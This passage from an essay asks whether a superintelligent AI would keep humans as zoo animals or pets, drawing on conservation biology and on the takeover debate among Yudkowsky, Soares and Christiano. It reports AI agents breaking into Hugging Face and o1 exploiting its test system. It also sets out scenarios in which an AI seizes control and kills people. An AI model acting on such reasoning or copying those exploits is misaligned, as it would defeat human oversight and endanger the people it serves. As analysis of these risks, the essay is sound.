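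According to gcoleman86, Kokotajlo said in 2026 that he and his colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at 70%. The essay describes that catastrophe as everyone dead, or close enough that the difference doesn't matter, which would presumably include a few people being kept alive in a small zoo.

Television has given the comparison a wider audience. BBC Two began showing the second series of *The Future with Hannah Fry*, presented by the mathematician, on 28 October 2026. The Irish Times' *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) reviewed it under a headline about whether AI could put people in zoos, as people had done with gorillas. The series had already aired in the United States, Canada and Australia in 2024, according to TechRadar's *How to watch The Future with Hannah Fry season 2 for free*. The producer's synopsis, Windfall Films' *The Future with Hannah Fry Series 2*, says that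 Fry asks whether superintelligent AI is inevitable and what would then become of humanity. A machine-generated summary of what appears to be the same film, Recall's *What Does the AI Boom Really Mean for Humanity?* (2024), says that it opens with the common ancestor of humans and gorillas and ends with the claim that the most advanced AI is more like a spreadsheet than a simple organism. That claim was made two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It also concerns how closely AI resembles a brain, and the habitat argument does not depend on such a resemblance.

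### Where the gorillas are

Wild gorillas outnumber those in zoos by hundreds to one, so zoos are not all that was left to gorillas after people took their habitat. Strindberg and colleagues estimated in 2018, from surveys on foot across western equatorial Africa, that about 362,000 western lowland gorillas were living there in 2013. Zoos worldwide hold roughly a thousand gorillas, nearly all of the same subspecies. However, Strindberg's team also found that the wild population was shrinking by about 2.7% a year, a rate that would halve it in about 25 years.

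Habitat loss is only part of the reason for the decline. Hunters kill gorillas for meat, and Ebola has killed a great many. Voigt and colleagues estimated that Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. Numbers fell fastest where people had cleared the forest, but most of the lost orangutans had lived in forest that was still standing, where the likely cause was killing by people. Great apes are therefore a poor example of Kokotajlo's habitat argument, though it describes well what humans have done to other species in general. In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, ranked land-use change as the largest direct cause of nature's decline on land, ahead of hunting and other exploitation.

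Zoos do not display mountain gorillas, but their numbers in the wild have been rising, and the most recent censuses counted 1,063. Rangers guard them, vets treat them in the forest, and tourists pay a lot to see them. They live more or less as gorillas do, on land that people have decided to leave to them. If an AI treated humans this way, humans would keep much more of their old lives than they would in captivity, but they would still have no say over the boundaries of their land.

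Zoos have been the last refuge for a few species. Conservationists call a species "extinct in the wild" when its only living members are in human care. Smith and colleagues reviewed the records of these species in 2023 and found that zoos keep most of the animals in populations that are far too small to be secure and descend from very few founders. *Partula turgida*, a tree snail from the Pacific island of Raiatea, survived in London Zoo after it had died out in the wild, but an infection killed the last one in January 1996 despite the keepers' efforts to save the species. An AI that kept a handful of humans for study would also have to sustain a very small population. It might be much better at this than zoos are, but it would have less reason than zookeepers to care if it failed.

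### What zoos are for, and who decides on breeding

Zoos began as collections for display, and most still depend on visitors. Modern zoos also describe themselves as places for conservation, education and research, and European Union law has required zoos to contribute to conservation and education since 1999. Conde and colleagues calculated in 2011 that zoos held about one in seven threatened species of land vertebrate. Zoos are therefore a mixed precedent for Kokotajlo's few survivors. They keep animals partly for science, but also because visitors pay to see them and many people care whether the species survive.

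Zoo animals do not choose where they live. Psyche's *How my life was shaped by meeting a lowland gorilla* describes Zuri, who was four and a half when the writer met her. Two other zoos had already tried and failed to settle her into their gorilla groups. Zoo animals also have little choice about having young. Zoos in Europe and North America run joint breeding programmes, in which a coordinator for each species recommends which animals should breed and which should move to another zoo. Some female gorillas take human contraceptive pills.

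Coordinators rely on a number called *mean kinship*, which measures how many close relatives an animal has in the captive population. The kinship of two animals is the chance that a gene picked at random from one, and the matching gene picked from the other, are copies of the same ancestral gene. It is 1/4 for full siblings and 0 for unrelated animals, and an animal's kinship with itself is 1/2 if its parents were unrelated. An animal's mean kinship is then:

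mean kinship = (sum of its kinships with every living animal, including itself) ÷ (number of living animals)

In a herd of five where three are full siblings and the other two have no relatives in the herd, each sibling has a mean kinship of (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4) ÷ 5, or 0.2. Each of the other two has a mean kinship of (1/2) ÷ 5, or 0.1. The coordinator would want the two unrelated animals to breed first, because they carry genes that the herd could easily lose, while the siblings' genes are already common.

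In February 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because his genes were too common in the European breeding programme. Other zoos had offered to take him, and more than 20,000 people had signed a petition. The zoo replied that his place should go to a giraffe with rarer genes. This was a sensible way to manage a population. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity could reason about people in the same way, so the value it placed on the species would not make any particular person safe.

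### How well captive animals live

Gorillas in captivity need more than food and shelter. David Hancocks, an architect who ran the zoo in Seattle in the 1970s, told Radiolab (2024) that its gorillas lived in a small concrete building and were bored and "slowly going out of their mind". They had almost nothing to handle except their food and their own faeces, which they sometimes smeared on the wall. He replaced the building with a planted enclosure that opened in 1979, and many zoos have since copied the idea. Because Hancocks made the change himself, his account is better evidence of how bad the old building was than of how much the new enclosure helped.

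In a 2003 paper in *Nature*, Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason compared decades of published observations of 35 species of captive carnivores with how each species lives in the wild. Species that roam over large areas in the wild paced more in captivity and lost more of their young. Polar bears did especially badly. About 65% of their captive-born cubs died in infancy, and a typical enclosure was around a millionth the size of the smallest range a polar bear uses in the wild. How much a species depended on hunting did not predict how well it coped.

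Mason and others have since revised this. In 2016 Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues repeated the analysis with more data and confirmed that wide-ranging species pace more, but they found that hunting mattered after all, since species that chase prey over long distances also paced more. In 2023 Bandeli and colleagues tested several explanations for the effect of range and concluded that wide-ranging species probably struggle because they are itinerant, meaning that they keep moving to different parts of their range. If they are right, a bigger enclosure would help a polar bear less than a more varied one, or several that it could move between. All three studies compare species, so they can show which kinds of animal struggle but cannot prove why any one of them does.

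Clubb, Mason and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2008 on 786 female elephants that had lived in European zoos between 1960 and 2005. They compared the African elephants with a wild population in Amboseli National Park in Kenya, and the Asian elephants with working animals in the Burmese timber industry.

| Female elephants | Median lifespan |
|---|---|
| African, born in zoos | 16.9 years |
| African, Amboseli, natural deaths only | 56.0 years |
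| African, Amboseli, including deaths caused by people | 35.9 years |
| Asian, born in zoos | 18.9 years |
| Asian, born in captivity, timber industry | 41.7 years |

The timber elephants are the more informative comparison because they were also kept by people, and had to work, yet lived about twice as long as the zoo elephants. Transfers between zoos also seemed to shorten Asian elephants' lives, so decisions that suit a breeding programme may harm the animals that are moved.

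These figures are now old, and they cover zoos of very different quality. Scherer and colleagues revisited the question in 2023 with records from European and North American zoos going back to 1910. Adult survival improved in both elephant species over that period, although the improvement in Asian elephants since 1960 fell just short of statistical significance. Survival among the young had not clearly changed since 1960. Zoo elephants now survive better than some populations outside zoos and worse than others, so the large gap reported in 2008 no longer describes zoos in general.

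Elephants are also unusual among mammals in not living longer in zoos. In 2016 Tidière and colleagues compared 59 mammal species and found that 84% lived longer in zoos than in the wild, with the largest gains among short-lived species. Zoos protect small animals from predators and hunger, which kill many of them young in the wild.

The evidence therefore suggests that a powerful keeper can give most kinds of animal a long life, but it gives much less support to the idea that a keeper will know what a particular species needs. People took decades to notice that elephants were dying young, even though zoos had good reason to keep them alive. A superintelligence would presumably learn faster, and it could ask people what they need. But a long life would not settle whether Tegmark's captives had reason to lament, since he never suggests that they are ill.

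### Captives who understand

Unlike a zoo gorilla, humans would know that AI had decided where they would live, and could try to negotiate different terms. This is the plainest difference between the two cases, and how much it matters depends on timing. Before AI systems run everything, people can refuse to build them or insist on conditions. Afterwards they could still talk, but negotiation works when each side has something the other wants, and the first step of Kokotajlo's argument is that AI no longer needs human labour.

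Understanding would also make captivity harder for people, because they would know they were confined even in an enclosure as good as one where a gorilla might be content.

Understanding a lock does not guarantee escape either, if the keepers understand the captive better. In 1968 an orangutan called Fu Manchu repeatedly got out of his enclosure at the zoo in Omaha, Nebraska. His keepers at first blamed one another for leaving a door open. Once they started watching him, they discovered that he was picking the lock with a piece of wire, which he hid in his mouth between attempts.

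The other large difference is that zookeepers are accountable to people outside the zoo. In Britain a zoo needs a licence, and inspectors can recommend conditions for keeping it. Journalists and campaigners can embarrass a zoo, visitors can stay away, and scientists such as Clubb and Mason can publish its animals' death rates. In the mid-2000s Detroit Zoo gave up its elephants because its director thought it could not keep them well. These checks are unreliable, as Marius's case shows, but much of the pressure to improve zoos has come from outsiders.

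The outsiders zoos answer to are all human. When campaigners asked New York's courts to release an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo, human lawyers argued both sides, and in 2022 the state's highest court ruled against her five to two. The all-powerful AI Tegmark describes would have no outsiders to answer to. If there were several powerful AI systems, they might answer to one another if some of them cared how the others treated people, but people's safety would then depend on relations among those systems.

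Captivity can end, at least for animals. Hunters killed the last wild Arabian oryx in 1972, but zoos had been breeding the species since the 1960s, and in 1982 conservationists released a herd in Oman. It grew to about 450 animals before poachers returned in the 1990s. By 2007 only 65 were left, and Oman had cut the reserve by 90%. Other releases have done better, and the species is no longer extinct in the wild. The oryx depended on human decisions throughout, and humans who could not free themselves from an AI's zoo would depend on the AI's decisions in the same way. Permanent captivity would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, even if the AI kept people healthy.

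## Whether an AI would keep any humans alive

Zoos keep gorillas because people want to see them, study them or save them from extinction. An AI that controlled the world would need a reason of its own to keep people, strong enough to outweigh the drawbacks of keeping them. Some writers have proposed that an AI might keep people as a means to something else it wants, such as knowledge or labour. Other proposed reasons depend on the AI caring about people for their own sake, even if only slightly, or expecting someone else to punish it for killing them.

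### Something to study, use or learn from

In 2023, the year he founded the AI company xAI, Elon Musk proposed scientific interest as a reason an AI would keep humans alive. He wanted to build an AI that was as curious as possible about the universe, and he expected it to favour humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. He compared people to chimpanzees, saying that humans could hunt down every chimpanzee but don't because they are glad that chimpanzees exist.

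Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to this kind of argument in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine an AI that loves symmetry instead of truth. Such an AI could get more symmetry from people by rearranging their atoms than by keeping them alive. Even if it insisted on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the clones using as few resources as possible. Farmers who mainly wanted eggs and meat did something similar to chickens. They bred birds that lay faster and others that grow breasts so heavy they cannot walk, and kept them in the cheapest conditions.

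An AI interested in its own origins might not need living people. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could preserve human brains, or keep a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged.

This does not quite rule out Kokotajlo's few captives, since a scientist may want the original in case a copy leaves out something nobody has noticed. But a small colony would be enough for that, and an AI that kept humans only out of curiosity would have no reason to treat them well. American laboratories infected chimpanzees with hepatitis for decades because the animals were so informative about human disease. The National Institutes of Health stopped supporting such research only in 2015, after years of pressure from people who cared about the chimpanzees themselves.

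In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his book on AI, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) gives labour as the reason an AI would keep humans alive. People already build AI's data centres and power stations and mine the rare earths it needs, and countries compete to do more of it. Stock asks why a superintelligence would get rid of such cheap and willing servants. He also describes how it could do so if it grew tired of them. It would wait a century while people put AI in charge of transport and commerce and trained robots to do everything that humans do, then switch itself off without warning, and the world would go dark.

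Stock does not expect this to happen, but his story undermines his case for keeping the servants, because by the end of the century its robots can do all the work that made people worth keeping. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI could replace human advice too. A superintelligence that wanted a variety of opinions could design minds that are far more varied than human ones and need fewer resources to run. Usefulness therefore protects people only while AI still depends on them for chips and electricity.

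The environmental journalist Andrew Revkin starts from AI's need for energy and information. He suggests that a living planet will always hold more information than a dead one, so a superintelligence would have an interest in a thriving biosphere, with humans among the conserved species. He tried the idea on Google's chatbot Gemini, which generated support but also the objections that evolution produces new information very slowly and that an AI might record what it wanted from living things and then run simulations instead. Revkin asked whether anything could model soils and deep seas well enough to do without the real ones. Gemini's answer cited *computational irreducibility*, the idea that for some systems there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to let them run.

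Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so Gemini's answer adds little support. Even if the biosphere is irreducible in this way, the argument gives an AI more reason to keep forests than to keep people. Humans are the main reason other species are disappearing, so an AI that valued living things for their information might want far fewer humans.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

Stock also argues that AI would have no reason to compete for Earth, because machines do best in a cold vacuum and space has plenty of energy. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development similarly claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky answers them with a calculation in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

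Nearly all the energy available in the solar system comes from the Sun. A large enough industry could collect almost all of it with a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical swarm of solar collectors surrounding the Sun. Earth would then freeze unless the AI left a gap for it. To see how much energy would go through the gap, picture a sphere around the Sun whose radius is Earth's distance, *d*. Sunlight spreads evenly over the sphere's surface, which has an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, catches the light that falls on a disc of area π*R*². Its share is therefore:

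π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = *R*² ÷ 4*d*²

*R* is about 6.4 million metres and *d* about 150 billion metres, so the share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky argues that the small size of this loss should not reassure us. He gives the example of Bernard Arnault, a luxury-goods billionaire with a fortune of $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give that much to whoever asks for it, but he would also have to want to, and he doesn't send them the money. Likewise, an AI with no interest in people would get slightly more of whatever it did want by closing the gap.

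Keeping people alive without keeping Earth as it is could take even less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Enough power for 8 billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |

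The second row leaves out the losses in turning energy into food, which would multiply the energy needed at least a hundredfold if people went on growing crops. The figure in the first row is also too low. Yudkowsky posted the same piece on the discussion forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, where a reader pointed out that the collectors would give off waste heat. Earth would receive about as much of this heat as it does sunlight. Doubling the heat Earth absorbs would raise its temperature by about 19%, measured from absolute zero, or roughly 50°C. The AI would therefore have to leave a gap for sunlight and also either build a heat shield or direct the waste heat elsewhere.

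Other readers criticized the comparison with Arnault because he has given about $100 million to charity, a share of his fortune more than a million times the share Earth would need. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Arnault chose the causes himself, and that humanity would be only one of countless things an AI could spend its resources on. One reader proposed a different comparison, in which you found a company that earns $77 a year, Arnault seizes it and builds it into a $170 billion business, and you then ask him for $77 a year so that you don't starve.

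Most people would expect Arnault to agree to that. The new version adds that humans created the AI and are asking only to keep something they already have. But these facts would move only someone who felt some gratitude or respected prior claims, so Yudkowsky's point still holds. The fact that keeping humans alive would take few resources helps them only if the AI already gives their interests some weight.

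The calculation also assumes that some AI would want *all* the sunlight. Yudkowsky's evidence for this kind of drive is a hacking exercise that OpenAI gave to its model o1 in 2024. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made it print the answer. Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on harder and harder problems produces this persistence, and that a company with an easygoing AI would replace it with a more profitable one.

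A reader countered with HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex. Its developers rewarded it for winning but not for winning quickly, and it takes its time once a win is certain. An AI whose goals were equally easy to satisfy might leave most of the Sun's energy unused. Yudkowsky answers that an AI would probably have many goals, and that a little more energy would always help with at least one of them. This is plausible, but one of those goals might give some weight to people.

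### Whether trade would protect people

People might try to trade for their sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in which Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Both want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both finish sooner.

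| | Hours of work without trade | Hours of work with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 50 | 45 |

However, the example compares trading with leaving each other alone. It does not show that Freedonia gains more from trade than it would from taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky uses horses as a counterexample. They could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the price of their hay. The United States had more than 20 million horses in 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. If an AI could get more from the land and energy that keep a person alive than from anything the person could sell it, trade would not save that person.

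Some of Yudkowsky's readers replied that he had ignored what AIs could lose by taking things by force. Billionaires trade with workers, and powerful countries trade with neighbours that have hardly any army, because the stronger side usually does better by making a deal than by fighting. AI systems will also start out in a world with contracts and property rights, and they may find it easier to grow rich within those rules than to overthrow them. Others answered that AIs could eventually produce everything while humans only collected an income from property or taxes. The AIs would then all gain by agreeing to stop paying. How long trade protects people therefore depends on how long they can deter AIs from breaking the rules, and the AIs' advantage would grow as they took over the army and the police as well as the factories.

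### A very small amount of kindness

In a LessWrong post, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them. It would take the energy in living things as well as the Sun's, because it could have both. It would also have a reason to act early, since people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten it. Soares grants that there are still many horses, but says this is because some people like having them around. An AI that liked having people around would spare people too. He thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it grew more capable, would be almost as hard as solving alignment completely.

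The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares had not considered how little is at stake for the AI. He guesses that killing everyone would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of this gain would come from speed, because keeping Earth habitable would require the AI to expand more carefully, which might delay it by about a month. If it expected to use the resources of space for 10 billion years, a month would be about one part in 120 billion. With so little to gain, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would determine whether it let people live.

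Christiano also thinks such a preference is fairly likely. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things such as animals, fictional characters and gods that most of them don't believe in. He also doesn't think a possible second superintelligence changes much. Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agrees with him, estimates that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human without greatly increasing the resources needed to keep people alive.

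Human treatment of other species offers some support for Christiano. Deutz and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world spends $124–143 billion a year on protecting biodiversity, more than a billion times his $100. But they estimated that governments spend $274–542 billion a year on farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that harm it. Since 1500, people have driven more than 80 of roughly 6,000 mammal species to extinction. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another LessWrong post, observes that the species now in danger are the ones that are costly to preserve in some way. That would be good news for humans if keeping them alive cost as little as Christiano thinks.

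Protected areas cover about 17% of the world's land. If an AI protected even a tenth of that share of the mass of the Sun's planets, it could easily include Earth, which makes up only about 0.2%. But Joppa and Pfaff found in 2009 that countries tend to put protected areas on high, steep ground far from roads and cities, where few people would have built anyway. Earth would be in heavy use, at least at first, because all of the AI's factories and computers would be there. An AI that would spare Earth once it had the rest of the solar system might not leave it alone before then.

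Humans may also be a poor guide to AI. They are a single example of an intelligent species, and their kindness may come from peculiarities such as raising helpless children or living in small groups that traded favours. Christiano replies that a long list of possible causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, since other minds would probably have some causes of their own. Developers, for example, train AI systems on the writing of people who are often kind, and reward the systems for at least appearing to be kind. He is more persuaded by the objection that evolution had largely shaped humans before they became clever enough to see when kindness was a disadvantage, while developers will keep training AI systems after the systems reach that point. If kindness lowers a system's reward often enough, training might remove it.

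OpenAI's agents provide a little evidence on both sides. They tended to help one another during the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that concern for others can carry over from training into new situations. But most of that concern was for other agents.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a different objection in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*. An AI might care slightly about "free people getting what they want" and still act on that concern in a terrible way. It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity dies the first time someone wishes for its destruction. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Or it might keep humans but edit them to suit its other preferences, much as a conservationist might remove malaria mosquitoes from an otherwise protected swamp.

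Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness sound much harder than it is. If people wanted to help a weaker species that could talk, they would ask it what it wanted, learn that it did not want to die, and try something else. Soares conceded that the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep people and warp them rather than kill them. One of Yudkowsky's readers found that prospect worse than extinction, because an AI with a trillionth part of kindness might also have as much cruelty.

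### Who else might be watching

An AI that cared nothing for people might still worry about what others would think of it. It might one day meet an alien superintelligence that preferred to deal with AIs that had not betrayed their makers. Or it might suspect that it was living in a simulation, where someone was testing whether it would spare the people who built it. Sparing humans would be worthwhile if

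*p* × *r* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that such a judge exists and would reward it, *r* is the size of the reward as a share of the AI's resources, and *c* is the cost of sparing humans. If *c* is the sunlight share and *r* is only 1%, then *p* has to exceed about 1 in 22 million.

This is a low bar, but nobody knows how to estimate *p*, and judges might reward many other things. Soares asks why anyone would reward an AI for sparing humans rather than for making giant gold obelisks. Christiano thinks survival matters a great deal to any civilisation that evolved, so a reward for sparing one's makers is less arbitrary than a reward for obelisks. He adds that humans who kept control of their own AI might offer such rewards themselves. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks this hope is partly circular, because humans can bargain this way only if they had some chance of solving alignment.

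Yudkowsky and Soares think the most plausible story in which humans live on is one where the AI kills everyone but keeps records of them. The AI's probes eventually meet aliens who buy a copy and run the recorded humans in their own zoo, where the humans can argue about whether everyone really died.

### Extinction, a remnant or most people

How many people survive depends on the AI's reason for keeping them and on how secure the AI is when it makes the decision.

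| The AI's situation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| It is indifferent to people and always wants more energy | Extinction |
| It wants people only for study or as something to sell | A small remnant, or only records |
| It cares slightly about people but is fighting for control | Billions may die, with some survivors |
| It cares slightly about people and has no serious rivals | Most people live, without power |

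Christiano worries most about the third case. An AI that already controls everything would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but the same delay could decide a war between two AIs, and an AI that was still weak might kill people because it had no other way to control them. He puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Another commenter on Soares's post first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a one-in-three chance that it would kill everyone. The commenter later lowered the first estimate to about 20%, and put the chance that more than half of all people would die at about 40%. Both acknowledge that their figures are guesses.

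People could also survive a takeover and die later because saving them had come to require too many resources. Leaving Earth alone takes few resources while it still has air, water and farmland. If other AIs had begun to take the planet apart, someone would have to build a new home for the people on it, and an AI that cared only slightly about them might not do so.

Soares says he has not thought much about which of these outcomes is most likely, because in all of them humanity loses nearly everything it could have done with the rest of the universe. Shulman objects that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

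## Pets: comfort under another's power

Most of the reasons an AI might have for keeping people would save only a few, or save them without making them comfortable. An owner's affection for a pet is more promising. People generally want their dogs and cats to be happy, and spend money and effort on this without expecting work in return. Writers who compare humans to pets therefore tend to agree that the humans would survive and live well, but disagree about whether that would be enough.

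### From Butler's horses to Musk's house cat

The comparison goes back at least to 1863, nine years before *Erewhon*, when Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, he predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In a passage reprinted by the blog Rough Type, he added that people would probably be better off domesticated than wild, since humans treat their own animals "with great kindness". He claimed that even eating animals had done them more good than harm. He expected machines to be kind because they would depend on people, as people depend on animals, but that reason would stop applying in the same way as Stock's argument about servants. Butler did not recommend the arrangement, and his letter ends by calling for a war to the death against machines.

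The best-known version of the pet analogy is the remark that, if we're lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about an early robot, attributes it to Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky meant it as a warning. He had just said that if computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive at the computers' "sufferance".

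It is uncertain how accurately Darrach quoted Minsky. Minsky later said that the article misquoted him on another point, a forecast of human-level machines within three to eight years, and Darrach also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* gives a different version, dated to 1967, in which Minsky says that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". Minsky also liked to shock people. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, recalls that a former associate of Minsky's advised him not to use an outrageous remark unless Minsky said it three times. The line about pets is probably Minsky's in some form, but it is weak evidence of what he expected to happen.

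People often quote Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, as saying that humans will be to robots what dogs are to humans and that he is rooting for the machines. In *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987), these remarks answer two separate questions. Shannon said he was "rooting for machines" when Liversidge asked whether the growing strength of chess computers depressed him, and he made the remark about dogs later, when asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. *Omni* magazine ran a slightly different text of the interview, so its editors may have changed the wording. Someone had joined the two remarks by March 2001, when *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine* (Fehlinger, 2001) passed on the combined version, and TechRadar has since used it as a quote of the day. The combined version makes Shannon sound eager for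 humans to become subordinate, but he doubted that machines would take over, according to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*.

Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has repeatedly changed his mind about AI. In 2007 he believed that thinking robots would never exist, according to ABC News' *Three Minutes With Steve Wozniak*. By March 2015 he found the future "scary and very bad for people" and wondered whether humans would be gods, family pets or ants, as Quartz reported. Three months later he found the idea of being a pet comforting, and told a technology conference that robots would treat people much as people treat dogs and that this would turn out "really good for humans", according to Fortune (2015). ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* adds that he had started feeding his own dog steak and chicken every night, on the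 principle of treating others as you would want to be treated.

MacDailyNews (2018) reported that by January 2018 AI did not scare Wozniak at all, because he thought machines were far less capable than a young child. In 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, though he told Fortune (2023) that he was worried about misuse and not about AI itself. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* reports that he has since signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Most of these changes in his views concerned how capable machines would become. He changed his mind about whether a pet's life would be a good one only in 2015, when he decided that the robots would realise they needed us, a reason much like Butler's.

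Elon Musk used the comparison to argue that people should avoid becoming pets. At a conference in June 2016, he said that being "like a pet, or a house cat" was the benign outcome of extremely intelligent AI and that he did not love the idea, Trusted Reviews reported. Like Minsky, he treated a pet's life as about the best that people could expect from such machines. He proposed a "neural lace", a wireless link between brain and computer, to help people keep up, according to South China Morning Post (2016).

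### Dogs, wolves and pugs

Zoos usually try to preserve gorillas' wild traits, because visitors and conservationists value the wild animal. Dog owners want company, and breeders have spent centuries changing dogs to suit them.

Dogs, unlike zoo gorillas, also far outnumber their wild relatives. The world has an estimated 700 million to a billion dogs and perhaps 200,000 to 250,000 grey wolves, or a few thousand dogs for every wolf. People shot, trapped and poisoned wolves across much of Europe and North America while feeding dogs at home. An AI that enjoyed human company as much as people enjoy the company of dogs might keep billions of humans.

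Roughly three-quarters of dogs roam freely and live largely on human scraps and rubbish, rather than as pets in the usual sense. Paul and colleagues followed free-ranging dogs in West Bengal and reported in 2016 that only 19% of the pups survived to breeding age. A species can therefore be numerous even though most of its members die young.

Pets also depend on their owners continuing to want them. American animal shelters killed about 600,000 dogs and cats in 2024, many of them healthy animals that nobody had taken home.

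Some dogs have managed without owners. Dingoes descend from dogs that people brought to Australia more than 3,000 years ago, and they have lived wild there ever since. A pug could not do the same, because the more thoroughly breeders adapt an animal to life with people, the less able it is to live without them.

### How a keeper could reshape people

Breeders change animals by deciding which of them have young. Geneticists estimate how fast a trait will change with the *breeder's equation*:

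*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S* is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of their whole generation. *h*², the trait's heritability, is the share of that difference that their young inherit on average. *R* is the resulting change from one generation to the next.

Suppose a keeper scores people from 0 to 100 for docility, and the average is 50. If the keeper allows only a group averaging 65 to have children, *S* is 15. With a heritability of 0.4, the next generation's average would rise 6 points to 56. If *S* and the heritability stayed the same, the average would reach 80 after five generations, or about 125 years.

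Temperament can change this quickly. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in the Soviet Union, choosing only the calmest around people. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that 18% of the pups in the tenth generation belonged to the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked the researchers as dogs do. By the twentieth generation, 35% did. Accounts of the experiment often mention the foxes' floppy ears and spotted coats, but Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the founding animals came from Canadian fur farms, where some of these traits already existed.

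Breeding for looks has often harmed dogs. Evans and Adams surveyed British breeders and found in 2010 that 86% of bulldog litters needed a caesarean, largely because the pups' heads are so big. McMillan and colleagues studied more than 580,000 British dogs and in 2024 put the median lifespan of French bulldogs at 9.8 years, compared with 12.5 for dogs overall. Flat-faced dogs often struggle to breathe, but they remain popular, partly because their faces look like a baby's. Their owners love them, and buying them encourages breeders to produce more.

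Selection may also have changed how dogs communicate. Kaminski and colleagues dissected dogs and wolves and reported in 2019 that dogs have a well-developed muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, which makes the eyes look larger and sadder. Wolves had only sparse fibres there. The researchers suggested that people had favoured dogs with this expression. Another team has since found a similar muscle in African wild dogs, which people never domesticated, so the explanation is uncertain.

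An AI that kept people because it enjoyed a particular trait in them would have a reason to encourage that trait. It might prefer people who were cheerful, grateful or easy to look after. It could edit their genes or shape them through their schooling and companions, which would work much faster than controlling who had children. The approving creatures in *AI 2027* are an extreme example. The change might also happen without the AI intending it. Many researchers think dogs began as wolves bold enough to feed near human camps, long before anyone bred them on purpose.

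People changed in this way might be perfectly happy. A spaniel presumably does not wish it were a wolf. But their happiness would be poor evidence that the arrangement was good for humans, because the keeper would have influenced what made them happy. Parents and schools also shape children who cannot consent, but those children can grow up to reject what they learned. A keeper that bred people for docility would reduce their ability to do that.

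If an AI gradually changed humans as breeding changed wolves, humans would notice more than the wolves did, at least in the first few generations, and could object. A well-aligned AI would presumably stop if they did. The comparison with breeding is therefore more worrying if the AI likes people but doesn't care much about what they want.

### Sparrow's friendly master

The philosopher Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people should refuse to be an AI's pets even if it is kind and will never change them.

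He relies on a theory of freedom that Philip Pettit set out in *Republicanism* (1997), which is named after a tradition of political thought that goes back to the Roman republic. On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is *arbitrary* if nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected. People are free when nobody dominates them, so philosophers call this freedom *non-domination*.

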